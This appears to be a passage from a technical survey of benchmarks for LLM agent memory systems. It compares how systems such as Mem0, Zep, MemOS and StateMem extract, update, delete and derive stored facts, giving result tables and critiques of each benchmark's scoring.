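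*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compared stored facts with a reference list after each session, and it predates FEB-30, which Toma and colleagues call the first benchmark of its kind. HaluMem's conversations follow 20 fictional users and contain 14,948 reference facts. The assistant in these conversations also makes false statements that the user never confirms, such as naming the wrong friend, and a memory system should ignore them.

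These are the results for the shorter of their two datasets. Memobase, MemOS and Supermemory are memory systems like Mem0.

| System | Reference facts found | Accuracy of stored facts | False statements ignored | Facts stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.91% | 60.86% | 56.80% | 16,291 |
| Memobase | 14.55% | 32.29% | 80.78% | 17,081 |
| MemOS | 74.07% | 59.55% | 44.94% | 71,793 |
| Supermemory | 41.53% | 60.83% | 51.77% | 22,551 |

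MemOS found the most reference facts, but it stored nearly five facts for every one in the reference, and it also stored more than half of the false statements. Memobase ignored most false statements but also missed most of the true ones. A system could easily improve its score on any one of these measures by doing worse on another. Several of the paper's authors work at MemTensor, which makes MemOS.

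Scores have since risen a lot. *MemReader* (2026) reports that a model trained for extraction found 96.57% of the reference facts on the same dataset. Better extraction was not enough to give it the most correct answers, though, which still came from MemOS.

*MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests for a subtler loss, in which a system keeps a fact but drops its condition. In one text, Thorne builds clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The stored memories include the automatons and a motivation chart, but not the threshold. When asked a question in which his motivation is 5, the answer model hedges instead of saying no.

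The benchmark has five datasets, and the team tested four memory systems. An LLM judge reads the memory store and the retrieved memories, then checks in order whether any trace of the fact exists, whether its critical details survive, whether the system retrieved it and whether the answer model used it. The judge identified the type of error correctly 98.4% of the time on a sample of 100 questions that people also graded.

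The first two checks are not clearly separated. Garg and colleagues class Thorne's missing threshold as a summary failure, but they call it a storage failure when a system remembers that Pixel watches birds from the kitchen windowsill but not that this is the only place Pixel does so.

The memory systems were most likely to lose conditions when the text spread them over three separate sentences, and all four lost some. Giving a memory system a stronger internal model generally didn't help, but the choice of model made a large difference in the insurance test. This may be because the insurance schema lists what to keep, while the memory systems have to choose which details to keep.

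### Stores that take different forms

Memory systems store facts in different forms, such as sentences, graphs or database rows, so a tester can't simply compare them all with one reference record.

The tests avoid this problem by comparing meaning instead of form. Garg and colleagues require only that a system can store a conversation, retrieve memories and return everything it has stored. Their judge accepts paraphrases and facts split over several entries. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) uses a similarly general test, which counts a writing error when the necessary information cannot be recovered from the stored memory.

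Scoring extraction still requires access to the memory store. Chen and colleagues could not score Zep because its interface had no way to return all the memories from a session. Memobase had the same problem, but they could install it locally and read its database.

Large stores are also hard to check, because a judge can't easily read tens of thousands of entries for every expected fact. Toma and colleagues therefore search the store by embedding first and pass only close matches to the judge. A correct fact in unusual wording may then count as missing, which brings back some of the retrieval error that direct inspection is meant to avoid.

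Finally, a system that saves every conversation verbatim passes any test of whether the information is recoverable, but it leaves all the interpretation to the read path. Garg and colleagues included such a system as a baseline. By definition it made no storage or summary errors, but it did worst on questions that required finding several scattered facts.

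## Testing updates and deletions

A memory system can store every fact correctly and still give wrong answers later, because facts change. Suppose a customer gives a shop's assistant a home address on Elm Street, a work address and a phone number in January. In May the customer moves to Quay Road, and in July they ask the assistant to erase the phone number. Four questions asked in August then each test the memory in a different way.

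| Demand | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Give the current value | Where do I live? | Quay Road |
| Keep the earlier values | Where have I lived, in order? | Elm Street, then Quay Road |
| Stop reporting a deleted value | What is my phone number? | No number on record |
| Leave other facts alone | Where do I work? | The address from January |

These demands conflict. A system that erases Elm Street when it learns about Quay Road can easily answer the first question but not the second, while one that never removes anything can answer the second but may also give out the phone number. A single score for "updates" hides such differences, so *Harness the Memory* (2026), which compares benchmarks, rates updating, resolving contradictions and forgetting separately. LongMemEval's knowledge-update questions, for example, ask only for the current value.

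### Overwriting, appending and versioning

Overwriting replaces the old value with the new one. Appending adds the new value and leaves the old one in place. Versioning keeps both but marks the old one as no longer valid, as Zep does.

| Demand | Overwriting | Appending | Versioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current value | Works if the system recognises which record to replace | The answer model must choose between old and new | Works if the read path respects the marks |
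| Earlier values | Lost | Kept, but possibly hard to put in order | Kept in order |
| Deleted value | Gone, if the system finds the right record | Still retrievable | Still retrievable unless the system also hides or erases it |
| Other facts | A mistaken match can destroy one | Safe | A mistaken match hides one, but is reversible |

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how well several of these designs give the current value, using 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020. In one case, a store received the statement that the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe, then a later one that he rides for TotalEnergies, and had to give his current team. On the 468 facts reserved for the final test, a store that appended every statement and searched by embedding ranked an outdated statement first 53.0% of the time.

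Sorting the two best matches by date is a simple repair that raised the share of questions with a current statement in first place from 46.4% to 92.5%. But for 97.4% of questions, the top five results still contained both a current and an outdated statement, which can mislead the answer model. Murshed compared two designs that ranked the same statement first on every question, so they would have tied on a test that scored only the top result. They differed only in the statements below it. When the statements showed no dates, the design that had removed outdated values led by 29.5 points with one answer model and 65.6 with another.

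Overwriting removes the outdated statement, but the system first has to recognise that two statements describe the same fact. This was easier when every statement used a person's full name. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard, the share of questions for which the store ranked the current value first fell from 97.2% to 16.9% with exact name matching, from 96.8% to 71.4% with approximate name matching, and from 85.9% to 51.3% when the store merged statements with similar embeddings. Benchmarks that repeat full names in every sentence therefore make overwriting look much easier than it is in ordinary conversation.

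A missed match is especially harmful if the system can't go back to the original text. In *Supersede* (2026), an agent rewrites a limited set of notes after each session and answers from those notes alone, so any old value it fails to replace stays in the notes and can make later answers wrong. Spencer cites an experiment with this kind of memory in which accuracy on LongMemEval's update questions fell from 68% to 28% as conversations grew 24 times longer.

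How well versioning works depends on how the system retrieves old facts and presents them to the answer model. Murshed found that Graphiti, the open-source engine behind Zep, marks old facts as invalid when new ones arrive, but that its default search ignores the marks. Spencer compared listing a fact's versions explicitly with a simpler format, a sentence describing the fact's history. The answer model got 72 of 81 questions right with the explicit versions and 79 with the sentences. Spencer attributes the difference to the list of old versions, which puts outdated values back in front of the model.

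### Acting on the current value

An agent often has to act on a fact rather than repeat it. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called MERIT. In one kind of task, a customer and a support agent agree on a partial refund and change the amount in a later session. In a third session, the customer returns to have it paid. The agent succeeds only if it makes the right tool call, which software verifies by checking a database. Other tasks involve server settings and calendar preferences.

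Two precautions keep the agent from succeeding without memory. Software checks that the needed value is absent from both the final session's input and the initial database. The database must also change from wrong to right during the final session, because in early runs some agents paid the refund too soon and later got credit for it. Agents without memory never succeeded in the first experiment.

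In that experiment, the agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini. With embedding retrieval, the retrieved text contained the current value in 55 of the tasks with a changed fact, but the agent used that value in only 30 of them (55%). The published success rates are consistent with a total of 60 such tasks. If that total is right, retrieval almost always found the current value, and most failures happened after retrieval.

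Mishra and Mishra call the remaining 45% the "ignore rate", but the retrieved text often included the old value too, with nothing to show which was newer, and agents averaged the two, asked the user or chose the old one. With the whole history in chronological order, the same model succeeded on 95% to 100% of these tasks. The 55% is slightly too low. A person checked 100 episodes and disagreed with the software on seven, all cases where the agent had used the value in a form that the software missed.

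Mishra and Mishra then repeated the test with three models.

| Memory | Success on changed facts, lowest to highest across models and domains |
|---|---|
| Embedding retrieval | 30–95% |
| Summary that a model rewrites after each session | 80–100% |
| Fact store that overwrites old values | 70–100% |

The rewritten summary did well because each new version kept the latest value. In the first experiment, the fact store did worse when combined with embedding retrieval than on its own, because retrieval brought back old values. The researchers built simple versions of all the memories themselves, so the results concern designs rather than products.

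An agent may also have a good reason not to act. Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 75% of the refund tasks even with the full history. It quoted the remembered amount correctly but declined to pay and asked for a supervisor's approval, because the only evidence for the change was the customer's word. That might be the right decision in a real shop. Testers can run each model with the full history to identify such cases and avoid counting them as memory failures.

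### Telling outdated answers from other errors

The earlier approach was to contradict a fact and ask for the newer version. Hu and colleagues did this with long numbered lists of facts in their benchmark, MemoryAgentBench. They put an invented contradiction of each true fact further down the list and told the systems that higher numbers are newer and take priority. With GPT-4o mini as the underlying model, BM25 retrieval scored 48%, Mem0 18% and Zep 7% on questions about a single fact. No system scored above 28% on questions that combine several facts.

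The reasoning model o4-mini scored 100% and 80% on the two kinds of question when the list had only 6,000 tokens, so the test is solvable. But the older version is the true one, so a model that relies on its pretrained knowledge gives the outdated answer for a reason unrelated to memory. The score also doesn't distinguish outdated answers from other wrong ones.

StateMemBench does separate them, because a language model matches each reply to the hidden pool of possible answers described earlier. The benchmark has 322 questions across 234 scenarios, of which 190 are short with one question each and 44 are long with three each. This report uses "trap answer" for what Fan and colleagues call the "drift answer", the answer that careless reading would produce.

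The scenarios cover five failure modes:

- **Status.** A value changes but the reader keeps the old conclusion. In one scenario, a user plans to put a quarterly bonus over $6,200 into a retirement account and leave one under $1,900 in checking. After a $7,017 bonus they loudly commit to the retirement account. The next bonus is $1,517, and the user asks whether it will go to the retirement account "like last time". It should stay in checking.
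- **Salience.** The correct value appears once, while a competing value comes up repeatedly, as in the earlier example of the BERT classifier.
- **Sequence.** A stated total becomes outdated when one of its inputs changes, as with the snack packs.
- **Compound.** Several of these problems occur together.
- **Anti-trap.** The earlier answer still holds, and the mistake is to discard it. For instance, someone later mentions another option without adopting it.

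These are the results with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the underlying model. LightMem is another memory system.

| System | Correct | Trap answer | Any other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | 14.9% | 64.0% | 21.1% |
| BM25 | 14.3% | 59.9% | 25.8% |
| Mem0 | 17.7% | 59.9% | 22.4% |
| LightMem | 1.2% | 14.9% | 83.9% |
| StateMem | 36.3% | 49.1% | 14.6% |

LightMem gave the trap answer least often, but only because it rarely gave any plausible answer, which shows why the pool matters. When the other systems failed, they usually chose the trap answer, even when the answer model could read the whole conversation.

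The overall score needs careful interpretation, even apart from the deliberate selection of traps. Almost every system did well on anti-traps, while the baselines scored near zero on salience, sequence and compound questions, so much of a baseline's score probably comes from questions it can answer correctly by changing nothing.

### StateMem and the wrapper

Fan and colleagues built a memory system called StateMem for this problem. After every message, a language model extracts facts and rules, marks any that the message replaces, and records which facts depend on others. When a fact changes, ordinary software flags the facts that depend on it for rechecking. The model that answers questions receives only the facts still in force, these flags, and an instruction to recalculate anything flagged. Replaced facts stay in the store but never reach this model, so the design suits questions about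 current values better than questions about past ones.

On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, StateMem reached an accuracy of 0.363, compared with 0.205 for embedding retrieval, the best baseline. On the smaller Qwen-3.5-9B it scored 0.233, almost the same as GraphRAG, which organises text into a graph and scored 0.224. Marking replaced facts made the biggest difference, raising accuracy on DeepSeek from 0.174 with extraction alone to 0.298. The dependency links helped on some questions but also made the system discard answers that were still valid, and the overall score was slightly higher without them, at 0.373.

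StateMem was built to counter the same mistakes that define StateMemBench's traps, so Fan and colleagues treat its lead on that benchmark as an upper bound. Even so, it gave the trap answer on about 158 StateMemBench questions and the correct answer on 117. On LongMemEval, StateMem scored 65.6%, above Mem0's 59.4% but slightly below the 66.6% that the same model scored with the whole history in context.

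Fan and colleagues also tested whether tracking changes helps other memory systems, using a wrapper that replaces only the final call to the answer model. The wrapper gives the model the full conversation and the passages the memory system retrieved. The model must first list, in at most 250 words, how each relevant value changed, ending with its current value. It must then answer by four rules: later values replace earlier ones, standing rules take priority over past instances, totals must be recalculated, and a fact lapses only if it expires or something explicitly replaces it.

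An improvement could come from the extra text or the extra writing alone. The control therefore gives the model the same conversation, passages and word limit, but asks only for relevant information, without a history of values or the four rules. The difference between the wrapper and the control measures how much the rules and value histories contribute.

On a sample of 60 StateMemBench questions, Mem0 with DeepSeek scored 28.3% alone, 56.7% with the control and 71.7% with the wrapper. With Qwen it scored 25.0%, 28.3% and 56.7%. Across six systems and both models, the wrapper beat the control by 15 to 32 points. On LongMemEval the difference was 12 to 25 points with Qwen, but between −5 and +5 with DeepSeek. Explicit tracking therefore seems to help a weaker model more generally, but a stronger model mainly on questions designed as traps.

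The wrapper is less informative about memory systems because it reads the entire conversation, which a memory system is meant to avoid. It scored at least 56.7% with Qwen on scenarios where StateMem scored 28.3%. When the conversation fit in the context window, determining the current values at question time worked better than maintaining them in a store.

### State drift when retrieval is perfect

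Fan and colleagues call a failure "state drift" when the relevant fact is in the model's context but the model acts on an outdated or incomplete version of it. To rule out retrieval errors, they gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash all the conversations that held the evidence for 306 LongMemEval questions. It answered 36 incorrectly. Two language models then judged each failure, first checking for other causes, such as a wrongly formatted answer or a failure to abstain when the answer was unknown. Both judges labelled 16 of the 36 failures (44.4%) as state drift.

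Requiring both judges to agree sounds strict, but their agreement was weak. The DeepSeek judge labelled 23 failures as drift and GPT-4o labelled 20. If the two had assigned those labels independently, they would still have agreed on drift in about 23 × 20 / 36 ≈ 13 cases, only three fewer than they did. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

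where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ the rate expected by chance. The judges gave the same verdict on 25 of 36 failures, so pₒ ≈ 0.69. Chance alone would give pₑ ≈ 0.52, so κ ≈ 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Two runs of the DeepSeek judge reached 0.67, but that shows only that the judge is fairly consistent with itself.

Two human annotators found less drift than the judges did. They labelled 12 failures from several benchmarks, half of them disputed by the judges. One annotator found drift in one case and the other in three, while the judge found it in six. Fan and colleagues therefore describe the judges' rates as a ceiling.

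The label also covers more than its name suggests. Ten of the 16 cases came from questions that require combining information from several conversations, and only two came from knowledge-update questions. In one case, a user discusses a 20-gallon fish tank at length and mentions a 5-gallon tank with a betta and, once in passing, a 1-gallon tank for a friend's child. When asked how many tanks there are, the model answers two instead of three. No value was replaced, so this is as much a counting mistake as a failure to track a change.

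The 36 failures show that perfect retrieval isn't enough, however one labels them. The evidence that drift is the main cause is much weaker. With so few failures, the 44.4% figure has a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 60%, which doesn't account for mistakes by the judges.

### Recalling old values and forgetting deleted ones

*MEME* tests history and deletion with separate tasks. In Tracking, a fact takes three values over an episode, and the system must list all of them from earliest to latest. An answer with a missing value or the wrong order fails. In Deletion, the user asks the system to remove a fact, and the system must stop reporting it.

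A system that remembers nothing would pass every Deletion question if the questions came only after the removal, because "I don't know" is then the right answer. The benchmark therefore asks each question before and after the deletion, and gives credit only if both answers are correct. If the user's hobby is pottery, the system must answer "pottery" the first time and stop giving that answer the second time. The benchmark applies the same rule to its questions about changes that spread to other facts.

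These are the scores with GPT-4.1 mini both inside the memory systems and as the answer model.

| System | Tracking | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | 69% | 45% |
| BM25 | 16% | 27% |
| Embedding retrieval | 46% | 17% |
| Mem0 | 43% | 21% |
| Graphiti | 4% | 9% |
| One Markdown file, edited by the model | 77% | 25% |
| Karpathy Wiki | 27% | 3% |

No memory system did well on Deletion, which scores an answer given before the user deletes a fact together with one given after. The combined score doesn't show which answer was wrong. Graphiti scored only 3% on exact recall of unchanged facts, so it probably answered many Deletion questions wrong before the user deleted anything.

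The judge must also fail any answer that names the deleted value, even if the answer does so to explain that the user removed it. That makes sense for a phone number the user wants erased, but for a cancelled plan, "You were going to Lisbon, but you cancelled" would arguably be the most helpful reply.

The two tasks can conflict directly. In an experiment on 20 episodes, replacing GPT-4.1 mini with the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 as the model that maintains the Markdown file raised Deletion from 20% to 80% but lowered Tracking from 70% to 20%. The model is instructed to update changed information and remove cancelled entries. Opus probably followed these instructions more faithfully, which also erased the history needed for Tracking. A tester who used only one of these tasks would have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether the stronger model improved the memory.

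### Deleting only what the user named

A deletion can also remove too much. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (Yang, 2026) tests for this with the ForgetEval benchmark, which distinguishes replacing a fact, releasing one that has served its purpose (such as a used login code), and purging everything tied to an identifier. After each operation, software searches the memory and checks that the ten best results contain the text that should remain and none of the text that should be gone.

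Some of the 385 difficult cases require deleting one email address while keeping a similar one, such as alice@x and alice.smith@x. Mem0 passed 12 of these 39 cases, and Lethe, a system that deletes by keyword, passed 32. In other cases, one sentence contains two facts and only one of them changes. Lethe, Mem0 and the memory store of the LangGraph framework each failed all 40 of these, but Lethe passed 31 when a language model planned each edit. Yang works at DeepLethe, the company that makes Lethe.

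Mem0 passed 68.3% of all cases when it stored text as given, but 43.6% when a language model decided what to add or change, because that model tended to link new facts to old ones and keep both. Yang ran the second setting with DeepSeek-V3 rather than Mem0's default model, so Mem0 may normally perform better than the 43.6% suggests.

MemPalace, which keeps everything verbatim and can't delete anything, failed all 385 cases. Yet it scored 40% on Memora, a benchmark of mostly recall questions, ahead of Lethe's 31%. Good recall therefore doesn't indicate whether a system can forget.

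Checking for exact text makes the test repeatable but sometimes unfair. Yang examined 50 of Lethe's failures and attributed 30% to the scoring, for example when a deleted identifier was part of a longer one that should stay. The check also covers only what a search returns, so a system could pass with the deleted value still on disk. This matters if the user has a legal right to have it erased.

*Reliable Agent Memory through Fine-Grained Transactions* (2026) checks the stored records more directly. Each of the 5,422 examples in its dataset, MemTransit, specifies the correct update action, the record it should affect and what the memory should contain afterwards. A tester can see whether a system chose the wrong action, changed the wrong record, or changed the right one but lost information it should have kept.

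## Testing relations and changes that no record states

The answers to many questions don't appear in any single record. Suppose a recruiter's agent collects these notes over a year:

- **January:** Ines works for Harrow Freight and walks to its office.
- **March:** Harrow Freight changes its name to Calder Logistics.
- **May:** Ines moves to a town 40 kilometres away.
- **July:** Calder Logistics dissolves.

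In April, the answer to "Who works for Calder Logistics?" includes Ines, although no record contains both names. In June, she presumably no longer walks to work, but the note about her move contains nothing about her commute. In August, nobody works for the company, although there is no record of Ines losing her job.

Each event affects the linked facts differently. The company keeps all its relations when it is renamed but loses its employment relations when it is dissolved. Ines's move changes her commute but not her employer. A memory system therefore has to find the link between two facts and determine how a change to one affects the other.

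Systems often fail to retrieve linked records together. *EvoMemState* (Xiang, Tang et al., 2026) tested five memory systems on questions that require several memories linked by an update, a conflict or a constraint. Three missed some of the necessary information in 58.0% to 61.8% of cases. The paper's own system stores links such as "supersedes" and "conflicts with", and follows them in both directions from each memory found by similarity search.

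### Computing on arrival or on demand

A memory system can work out such facts when a record arrives or when someone asks. For Vera's business trips, a system that computes on arrival would store the number of foreign trips and correct it as soon as the changed hotel booking came in. A system that computes on demand would store only the records, then find the relevant ones and count the trips when someone asked.

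| | On arrival | On demand |
|---|---|---|
| Work at question time | A lookup | Finding all the support and applying the rules |
| Main risk | A stored result becomes outdated | Retrieval misses one of the records |
| Wasted work | Results that nobody asks for | The same derivation, repeated for each question |

In a database, a view is a table computed from other tables, and a materialized view is one whose result is also stored. The database can keep the stored result correct because someone has defined in advance how to compute it. Gao and colleagues point out that an agent's memory lacks this advantage because its data is ordinary language and nobody defines the view until a question arrives. The system can't store every possible derived state either, because there are far too many combinations of people, periods and categories.

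Existing memory systems mostly update only the fact that a new record mentions. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) calls Zep's method the strongest of those it reviews. Zep marks old relations as invalid, but it handles one relation at a time. If a project's deadline changes, Zep doesn't check whether the meetings and team assignments planned around it still hold. StateMem, described earlier, is a compromise because it flags dependent facts when a new record arrives but leaves the answer model to recalculate them.

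### The same history with a harder question

Gao and colleagues compared the two kinds of question using histories from LoCoMo and LongMemEval. For each history, they kept an original question and added one whose answer required combining several records. Each system answered both questions from the same stored memories, so differences in what it had saved could not explain a difference in its scores.

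In one LoCoMo history, the original question is which futuristic game Nate said he was playing, and one record contains the answer. The added question is what Nate could play to relax, away from competitive gaming. To answer it, a system must list all the games he has played and remove those he has played in tournaments. A later record of Nate entering a chess tournament would remove chess from the answer, even if relaxing isn't mentioned there.

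Mem0 answered 86.7% of the original questions correctly, but only 33.3% of the added ones. Cognee, which organises memories as a graph, fell from 60.0% to 16.7%. The answer model scored 86.7% on the added questions when it received the whole history, so most of them were answerable.

The team then split each added question into two simpler ones, such as "Which games has Nate played?" and "Which has he played in tournaments?" Retrieving separately for each part helped some systems, but none exceeded 46.7%. When the answer model received the correct answers to both parts, it answered every added question correctly. The difficulty was therefore in obtaining the two lists rather than combining them.

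The study was small. All the percentages are consistent with a set of 30 questions, which would mean Mem0 went from 26 correct answers to 10. That drop is too large to be chance, but differences of a few points between systems would mean little.

### Refresh and preservation

The paired study tested each memory at a single point in time. To test whether answers stay correct as a history grows, Gao and colleagues asked 132 MemDerive questions at five checkpoints, after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the history. Systems added the new records to their existing memory instead of rebuilding it.

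For each question and each pair of successive checkpoints, let d be 1 if the correct answer changed between them and 0 if it did not. Let a be 1 if the system answered correctly at the earlier checkpoint, and b be 1 if it answered correctly at the later one. Then

refresh = Σ d·a·b / Σ d·a

preservation = Σ (1 − d)·a·b / Σ (1 − d)·a.

Refresh is the share of changed answers that the system gets right after the change, and preservation is the share of unchanged answers that stay right. Both count only questions that the system answered correctly at the earlier checkpoint, because otherwise it had no correct answer to update or preserve.

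Suppose a tester asks 20 questions in June and again in August, and the correct answers to eight of them change in between. In June, the system correctly answers five of those eight and ten of the other twelve. In August, it gives the new answer to two of the five, so its refresh is 40%. It still answers nine of the ten correctly, so its preservation is 90%.

If it gets everything else wrong, its accuracy in August is 11/20 = 55%. A copy of the system that stopped updating in June would score 10/20 = 50% on accuracy, 0% on refresh and 100% on preservation. Accuracy alone would barely distinguish a system that follows some changes from one that follows none.

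The four memory systems that Gao and colleagues tested preserved 91.03% to 92.86% of unchanged answers but refreshed only 35.71% to 63.64% of changed ones. Together, the systems refreshed 82.4% of explicit changes, where a new record in the support states the new answer, but 41.1% of implicit changes, where no new record does. Raw retrieval refreshed 83.3% of explicit changes and 63.1% of implicit ones.

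| System | Explicit changes refreshed | Implicit changes refreshed |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 90% | 56% |
| Cognee | 80% | 44% |
| MemoryOS | 78% | 32% |
| LightMem | 80% | 26% |
| BM25, whole sessions | 75% | 61% |
| BM25, single records | 78% | 37% |
| Embeddings, whole sessions | 83% | 81% |
| Embeddings, single records | 100% | 55% |
| Supporting records only | 100% | 99% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that memory systems update what a new record states but rarely update other facts that the change affects. The table supports this, but some of raw retrieval's advantage seems to come from showing the answer model more text, rather than from avoiding outdated stored results. Every system returned 15 items per question, and raw retrieval's items were whole sessions, which contain much more text than short memories. When it returned single records instead, its refresh on implicit changes fell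 to 37% and 55%, about the same as Cognee and Mem0.

The memory systems repeated the previous answer after only 10 to 20 of the 106 changes, so most of their failures were other kinds of errors. Raw retrieval tended to repeat old answers after explicit changes, because the outdated record still matched the question well.

Only 18 of the 106 changes were explicit, and each system's rate leaves out questions it had answered wrongly before, so a score of 90% on explicit changes could mean nine correct answers out of ten. The rates for the 88 implicit changes are more reliable, but the large share of implicit changes reflects MemDerive's focus on derived states, not how common such changes are in everyday use.

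### MEME's Cascade task

The Cascade task in *MEME* also tests implicit changes. In one episode, a user bikes to work because they live in Zaravel Heights, and says they will take the subway if they move. They later move and ask how they get to work. The correct answer is the subway, but the agent that keeps its notes in a single Markdown file answered "You bike to work."

The six memory systems averaged 3% on Cascade, and none scored above 5%. They did no better when the answer was one step from the change than when it was two steps away, so the length of the reasoning chain was not the main problem.

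The low scores partly reflect the answer model, GPT-4.1 mini, which scored 74% when given only the relevant facts but 3% when given the whole conversation. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the task with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*. That model scored 82.32% with the necessary evidence and 48.17% with the whole conversation, but only 3% to 9% with each of seven memory systems and a raw-retrieval baseline. A better answer model thus made the task solvable without making the memory systems much more useful for it.

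Bao and colleagues also checked what the systems retrieved for Cascade and Tracking questions. Depending on the system, the retrieved text contained the correct value or values for 59% to 91% of the questions, but the full chain of evidence for only 6% to 56%. In a Cascade question, the rule itself contains the new value ("if I move, I will take the subway"), so a system can retrieve the word "subway" without retrieving the statement that the user has moved.

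### Where the change got lost

*MEME* traces one software-project episode through all six systems. The correct answer changes from Hyunwoo Nam to James Lee, and every system gave the old name. All six had stored the rule and the old value, but they lost track of the change at different points.

| System | What happened to the record of the change |
|---|---|
| BM25 | It ranked too low to reach the answer model |
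| Graphiti | The system stored it, but the search returned only the rule and the old value |
| One Markdown file | The model read the file but did not pass on this entry |
| Karpathy Wiki | It stayed in a daily log, while the agent answered from a topic article |
| Embedding retrieval | The answer model received it but gave the old name |
| Mem0 | The answer model received it but gave the old name |

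Four of these are retrieval failures, which make sense because similarity search can match a question about the commute to the old commute and the rule about it, but may miss a message about a new flat. The other two are failures of the answer model. One episode can't show how common each kind is. Gao and colleagues locate such failures more systematically by asking separately about each intermediate fact.

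The team tried five remedies that left the design of the memory systems unchanged.

| Remedy | Cascade score |
|---|---|
| Automatically improved instructions for storing and searching | Near zero in all four systems tested |
| Retrieving up to 40 items instead of 5 | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 as the answer model | 2% on average, down from 3% |
| Removing the filler conversations | Still near zero |
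| A stronger model inside the memory system | 0–13%, except for one combination at 32% |

Over five runs, the improved instructions raised the Markdown agent's overall score from 27% to 52%, but its Cascade score fell from 7% to 2%. The added instructions told the model to record dependencies and update the facts that relied on them, so a general reminder was not enough to improve its Cascade score.

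A sixth experiment prompted the answer model to find the rule, check whether its source had changed, and then give the current value. This raised embedding retrieval's score from 3% to 34% and Mem0's from 0% to 12%. These were the two systems whose answer model had received the change in the traced episode. The Markdown agent and Karpathy Wiki stayed at zero. The prompt isn't a practical solution because using it for every question lowered embedding retrieval's exact recall from 95% to 55%.

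### Why one combination worked

The Markdown agent reached 32% with Claude Opus 4.7 maintaining the file. It did so by reasoning about new information as it arrived. When the user stated a rule, Opus wrote it down as a separate entry labelled "Contingency". When a change arrived, Opus looked for contingencies that depended on it and wrote the resulting values into the file.

In the tendinitis episode described earlier, Opus recorded that the condition had cleared up and that the user now does yoga twice a week at Crysthene Pool. A later question about where the user exercises needed only a lookup, because the file stated the current value. When a change had no replacement rule, Opus removed the dependent facts and noted that the user should confirm them again, which also helped on the Absence task.

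Opus didn't help the other memory systems. Using Opus, Mem0 scored 3% and Graphiti 0%, because both lost the "if" in the rules when they split conversations into facts or relations. The improvement therefore required both a model that could apply the rules and a store that kept them intact.

Each episode with Opus cost $1.52, about 23 times as much as with GPT-4.1 mini. GLM-5.1 reached 13% at 1.8 times the original cost. Opus also paraphrased much of what it stored, which lowered exact recall from 95% to 60%.

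The 32% comes from a single run on 20 episodes, and the published percentages are consistent with about ten correct answers out of 31. Three later runs with a newer answer model averaged 38%, with a standard deviation of 11 points, so the improvement is real but its size is uncertain.

Some memory systems handle such changes better than MEME's near-zero results suggest. On the Cascade Propagation task in *RECON* (2026), the memory system Supermemory scored 0.708 and three others scored between 0.49 and 0.57, while the best model with the long history in its context scored 0.361.

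### Changes that only common sense reveals

People rarely state rules like those in MEME. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a system notices that a memory is outdated when no one in the conversation says so. The benchmark has 400 scenarios in histories of up to 150,000 tokens.

Half of the results concern changes to the same fact, such as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland, without saying they have left Seattle. The other half concern a change that affects a different fact, such as when a user who cycles to work every day later says they have broken a leg, which rules out cycling for now.

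Each scenario comes with three questions:

- **Direct:** Does the user still commute by bike?
- **False premise:** Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?
- **Planning:** Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

The second question tests whether the system corrects the user's outdated assumption. The third mentions neither the bike nor the injury, so the system has to take the change into account without a reminder. The replies are graded by an LLM judge that agreed with people 95.8% of the time.

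| System | Same fact: direct / premise / planning | Different fact: direct / premise / planning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 30% / 0% / 11% | 9.5% / 0% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 2% / 29% | 9% / 2% / 17% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 30% / 71% | 69% / 14% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Mem0 | 17% / 1% / 22% | 3.5% / 0% / 6.5% | 8.3% |
| LightMem | 52.5% / 1% / 23.5% | 21.5% / 0.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
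| CUPMem | 91% / 78% / 32% | 89% / 75% / 43% | 68.0% |

The first three rows show models that read the history directly. These models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better. All the memory systems ran on GPT-4o mini, and only LightMem and CUPMem, which Chao and colleagues built, scored higher than that model did on its own.

The premise questions were the hardest for almost every system. Gemini recognised 92% of the same-fact changes when asked directly, but corrected only 30% of the false premises. A test with only direct questions would have missed this weakness.

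LightMem often failed even when it had the information it needed. Its search returned the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct and premise questions, but usually ranked the old evidence first. Even with the new evidence available, it failed 56.1% of the direct questions and 99.0% of the premise questions. LightMem could have fixed the problem earlier, when the new information arrived. It found the related old memory in 60.5% of cases, but marked only 3.3% of those memories as needing an update.

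CUPMem makes that decision when a new session arrives. A model looks for older facts that the session could affect, including facts on other subjects, and decides whether to keep, replace or retire them. If a fact no longer holds but its new value is unknown, CUPMem marks it as unknown. CUPMem did well on direct and premise questions but worse than Gemini on planning. *TRACE* (2026) reports that in later tests on a subset of STALE, CUPMem scored 70% to 90% with a Qwen model and used about two million tokens for each group of scenarios.

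STALE is closer to ordinary conversation than MEME, but its answers are less certain because they come from expert judgement instead of computation. In one scenario, a user has grown used to life in Portland and later finds in their boot a bark scorpion driven indoors by dry heat. The benchmark treats this as evidence that the user no longer lives in Portland. But the user could be on holiday in Arizona, and an assistant might reasonably ask before changing its record.

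### Changing too much

The scorpion example illustrates the opposite mistake, discarding facts that still hold. A system could catch every outdated fact by treating everything connected to a change as outdated, but it would also discard many correct facts.

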